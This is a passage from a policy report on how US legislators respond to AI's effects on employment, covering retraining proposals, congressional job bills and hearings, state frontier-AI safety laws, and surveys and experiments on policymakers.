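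That remedy is older than ChatGPT. For *Constructing the 'Future of Work'* (2021), Schlogl, Weiss and Prainsack coded 195 documents published between 2013 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, think tanks and consulting firms. In the dominant account, technology caused labour market problems and individuals were responsible for adapting by learning new skills. Consulting firms tended to be optimistic and to favour leaving business alone, while governments saw more problems and proposed more intervention. Schlogl and colleagues also observed that scientific caveats tended to disappear when writers turned research into policy papers, much as Altman's caveat did in the Senate.

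State legislators still favour training. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states’ agility in responding to AI’s effects on labor market* (2026) reports that at the legislators' annual summit in July 2026, a Connecticut Democrat and a Utah Republican argued that states could use education and retraining to respond to AI's effects on work faster than the federal government. Retraining also suits AI companies, because it doesn't limit what they build or how employers use it. But legislators were recommending retraining years before AI companies had much to say about jobs, so its popularity is not good evidence of the companies' influence.

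### Bills about jobs in Congress

GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI, reviewed the bills on AI and work that members of Congress introduced between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026. It found six, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*:

- the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which is the Warner and Hawley bill
- the AI Workforce PREPARE Act
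- the Workforce of the Future Act of 2025
- the AI Workforce Training Act
- the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026
- the Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026

The bills would mainly improve data collection and support training. None seems to have become law. The Warner and Hawley bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to Policy Soup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), and the PREPARE Act had not moved past committee by July, according to LegiScan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025). The best evidence for the other four is older. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list with a section on employment, showed only one enacted AI law on 4 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

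Legislators have mainly asked for information. In March 2026 nine senators from both parties asked the Labor Department and the two main statistical agencies to add questions about AI to their surveys. They wrote that reports from companies, universities and the media gave an "uncertain picture", with some suggesting a high probability of job disruption and others suggesting employment growth, according to Government Executive's *Fed agencies told to track AI’s impact on the workforce*. Contradictory messages thus led the senators to ask for data first, much as the balanced speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made readers less willing to sign a petition.

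Data on how many firms use AI are poor. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any business function, rather than only to produce goods or services, and the share reporting AI use rose from 10 to 17 percent. Estimates for 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent, depending on the source and definition.

Asking for data can also be a way to postpone a decision. At a House hearing in April, the Republican chairman, Ryan Mackenzie, said Congress needs better insight before it offers legislative solutions (*Opening Statement of Chairman Ryan Mackenzie*, 2026). He also cited concerns about a "patchwork" of state rules. The industry's super PAC used the same word in its advert against Alex Bores. Three of the four witnesses came from an employment law firm, an association of human resources chiefs and the conservative group Advancing American Freedom. The fourth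 was a director of worker power at We Build Progress, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026).

GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, as some of the bills would require. In 2025, Governor Hochul changed New York's mass-layoff notices to require employers to disclose whether AI or automation was a cause. No employer had cited either cause when Bloomberg Government published *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*, although companies such as Goldman Sachs and Microsoft had announced layoffs or slower hiring while praising AI's savings. Employers may be more willing to credit AI when speaking to investors than on a government form, where a false statement could have consequences.

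Later bills are more ambitious. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who had signed the letter about data, introduced a bill to tax AI companies and spend the money on training and a stronger safety net. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists Gina Raimondo among the bill's supporters. She accepts the argument from history but still supports government help for the workers who lose out.

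Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, followed on 23 October with a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Anthropic's policy framework also proposed longer unemployment insurance when the jobless rate rises, but this is not evidence that Wyden took the idea from the company, because Congress has extended benefits in recessions for decades.

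### The hearing that played down mass unemployment

On 29 July 2026 a Senate subcommittee on employment discussed the PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the witnesses largely played down the prospect of mass unemployment and talked about changing skills instead. The four witnesses it quotes came from a local workforce board, a university research centre, a think tank and a group that promotes skills-based hiring, so the reassurance did not come directly from AI companies.

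In his opening statement, the subcommittee's chairman, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, said that there were many "doom-and-gloom predictions" but that mass displacement had not begun (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Holds Hearing on The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, 2026). He acknowledged that hiring of entry-level workers was somewhat weaker, and he wanted better data to help beat China in the AI race. Banks is an example of a legislator who acts without sharing the public's fear, whereas people in the experiments on the public often worried but did not act.

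In *AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told*, Ken Clark (2026), who runs the workforce board in Indianapolis, argued that AI would probably change work as the internet and e-mail had, when mailrooms and courier services shrank while web development and digital marketing grew. He also recalled that Silicon Valley had oversold cloud computing and big data, and inferred that its boldest predictions about AI would fail too. Distrust of technology companies can thus make people less worried about jobs, if they regard mass unemployment as another of the companies' exaggerations.

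Clark was more worried in his testimony than its title suggests. He cited the labour researcher Molly Kinder's forecast of concentrated losses among knowledge workers, and warned that employers who stop hiring juniors will run short of experienced staff. He also had an interest in describing AI as a skills problem, since boards like his connect people to training and he asked Congress to recognise their role.

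Company research reached the hearing through Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Her written testimony in *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026) drew on many studies, including one by Anthropic's economists, to conclude that AI had not yet caused broad job losses. She reproduced a chart from another of the studies, which showed job postings in the most exposed occupations falling from spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. She credited the chart to EIG, the think tank that published it, and named its two authors, but did not mention that one of them, Fabien Curto Millet, is Google's chief economist.

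The chart may well be right, since Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also found that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. But senators who wanted to account for the interests behind the evidence would have had to look up who produced it.

Palagashvili also objected to the payroll data behind the best-known findings on young workers, because payroll records leave out people who work for themselves. Solo self-employment in the ten occupations most exposed to AI was 20 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, while it hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Some of the young employees missing from payrolls might therefore be working independently. But these figures cover workers of all ages, and an experienced consultant seems more likely to start a business than a 22-year-old with no clients. Palagashvili called the pattern descriptive, not causal.

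The reassuring tone came from both parties. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, said at the hearing that conversations about AI were "very fear based" (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions Experts on How to Protect American Workers*, 2026).

### Whether jobs crowd out other risks in legislatures

Because a legislature's time is limited, attention to jobs could plausibly displace attention to AI safety, but Congress divides its time among committees. The July hearing took place in a labour subcommittee, which would not normally write rules for testing AI models, so it probably took very little time from the committees that do. Jobs and safety would compete for time mainly later, when party leaders decide which bills get a vote.

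Members of Congress don't seem to treat different AI risks as rival topics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Representative Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable to which a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives and academics. Members raised deepfake pornography, chatbots that handle sensitive government data, AI in the war with Iran and energy use. Min, a California Democrat, feared a "revolution" if Congress failed to prepare for AI's effects on constituents, and Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country was engineering its own destruction. Elsewhere in Congress that day, members were debating surveillance powers, the war and the homeland security budget. AI as a whole may have more trouble competing for attention with subjects like these than AI risks have competing with each other.

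Forty organisations, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, wrote jointly to Congress in 2026 to ask that AI legislation put workers at its centre. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), which helped lead the effort, later added the Future of Life Institute, a safety group.

Bills on jobs and on severe risks also advanced at about the same time. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill in September 2026, two weeks before Kelly published his list of supporters. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and Wyden's bill came out the same month. It looks more like attention to one issue spilled over to the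 other than displaced it, but the approaching midterm elections and public hostility to AI could have increased attention to both.

States have done more about severe AI risks than Congress has about jobs. California acted first, with a law on the most advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. New York was second, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to write safety plans and report threatening incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

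This comparison cannot show that reassurance about jobs has held back the job bills while worry about severe risks got the safety laws passed. The three states were chosen because they passed safety laws, so safety legislation is bound to look further along than job legislation. The comparison also sets state laws against federal bills, although Congress has not passed a law on severe AI risks either. And the two kinds of measure affect different numbers of businesses. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, of which there are few, while a tax or a reporting duty about jobs can affect thousands of employers, who may all lobby against it.

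New York offers a better comparison, because the same legislature considered both AI safety and jobs. A year after the RAISE Act, it passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would make listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees report each year how many jobs they had cut, created or left unfilled because of AI. Governor Hochul had not signed it by 27 August 2026, when its sponsors and trade unions urged her to, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The delay is weak evidence of her view of the bill, since she also took about half a year to sign the RAISE Act. The legislature was evidently still willing to act on AI after passing the safety law.

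The state committee reports are a poor guide to what legislatures do next. None of the 18 reports mentioned AI that pursues its own goals, yet California and Illinois, which both published reports, later passed laws on the most advanced systems.

### Surveys and experiments on policymakers

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff about how they use AI. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. They most often use it for background research. This gives companies another way to reach policymakers, because an aide who asks a chatbot how AI will affect jobs gets an answer from a product whose maker has a stake in the question. The published results do not cover what the chatbots answered or how worried policymakers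 are about any AI risk.

Public statements are a poor substitute for such a survey. Banks and Min both spoke with voters in mind, and either could be more or less worried in private. A useful survey would promise anonymity and ask legislators and their staff to rate job loss, misuse and loss of control separately.

In an experiment that the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff published in 2023, thousands of US state legislators received e-mails about AI policy. The legislators were about as likely to follow up on e-mails containing stories as on those containing expert information. The experiment did not measure what they believed about AI's dangers. No experiment appears to have tested whether reassuring policymakers about jobs changes their concern about other AI risks, or their votes.

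There are also too few legislators for such an experiment. Detecting an effect as small as the optimistic speech's 2.6 points takes about 10,600 people, half in each group, and the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators and 535 members of Congress. Researchers could add staff, who write much of the advice that members read, although staff don't vote. An effect too small to measure could still matter, because a shift of 2.6 points in the Senate would be two or three votes.
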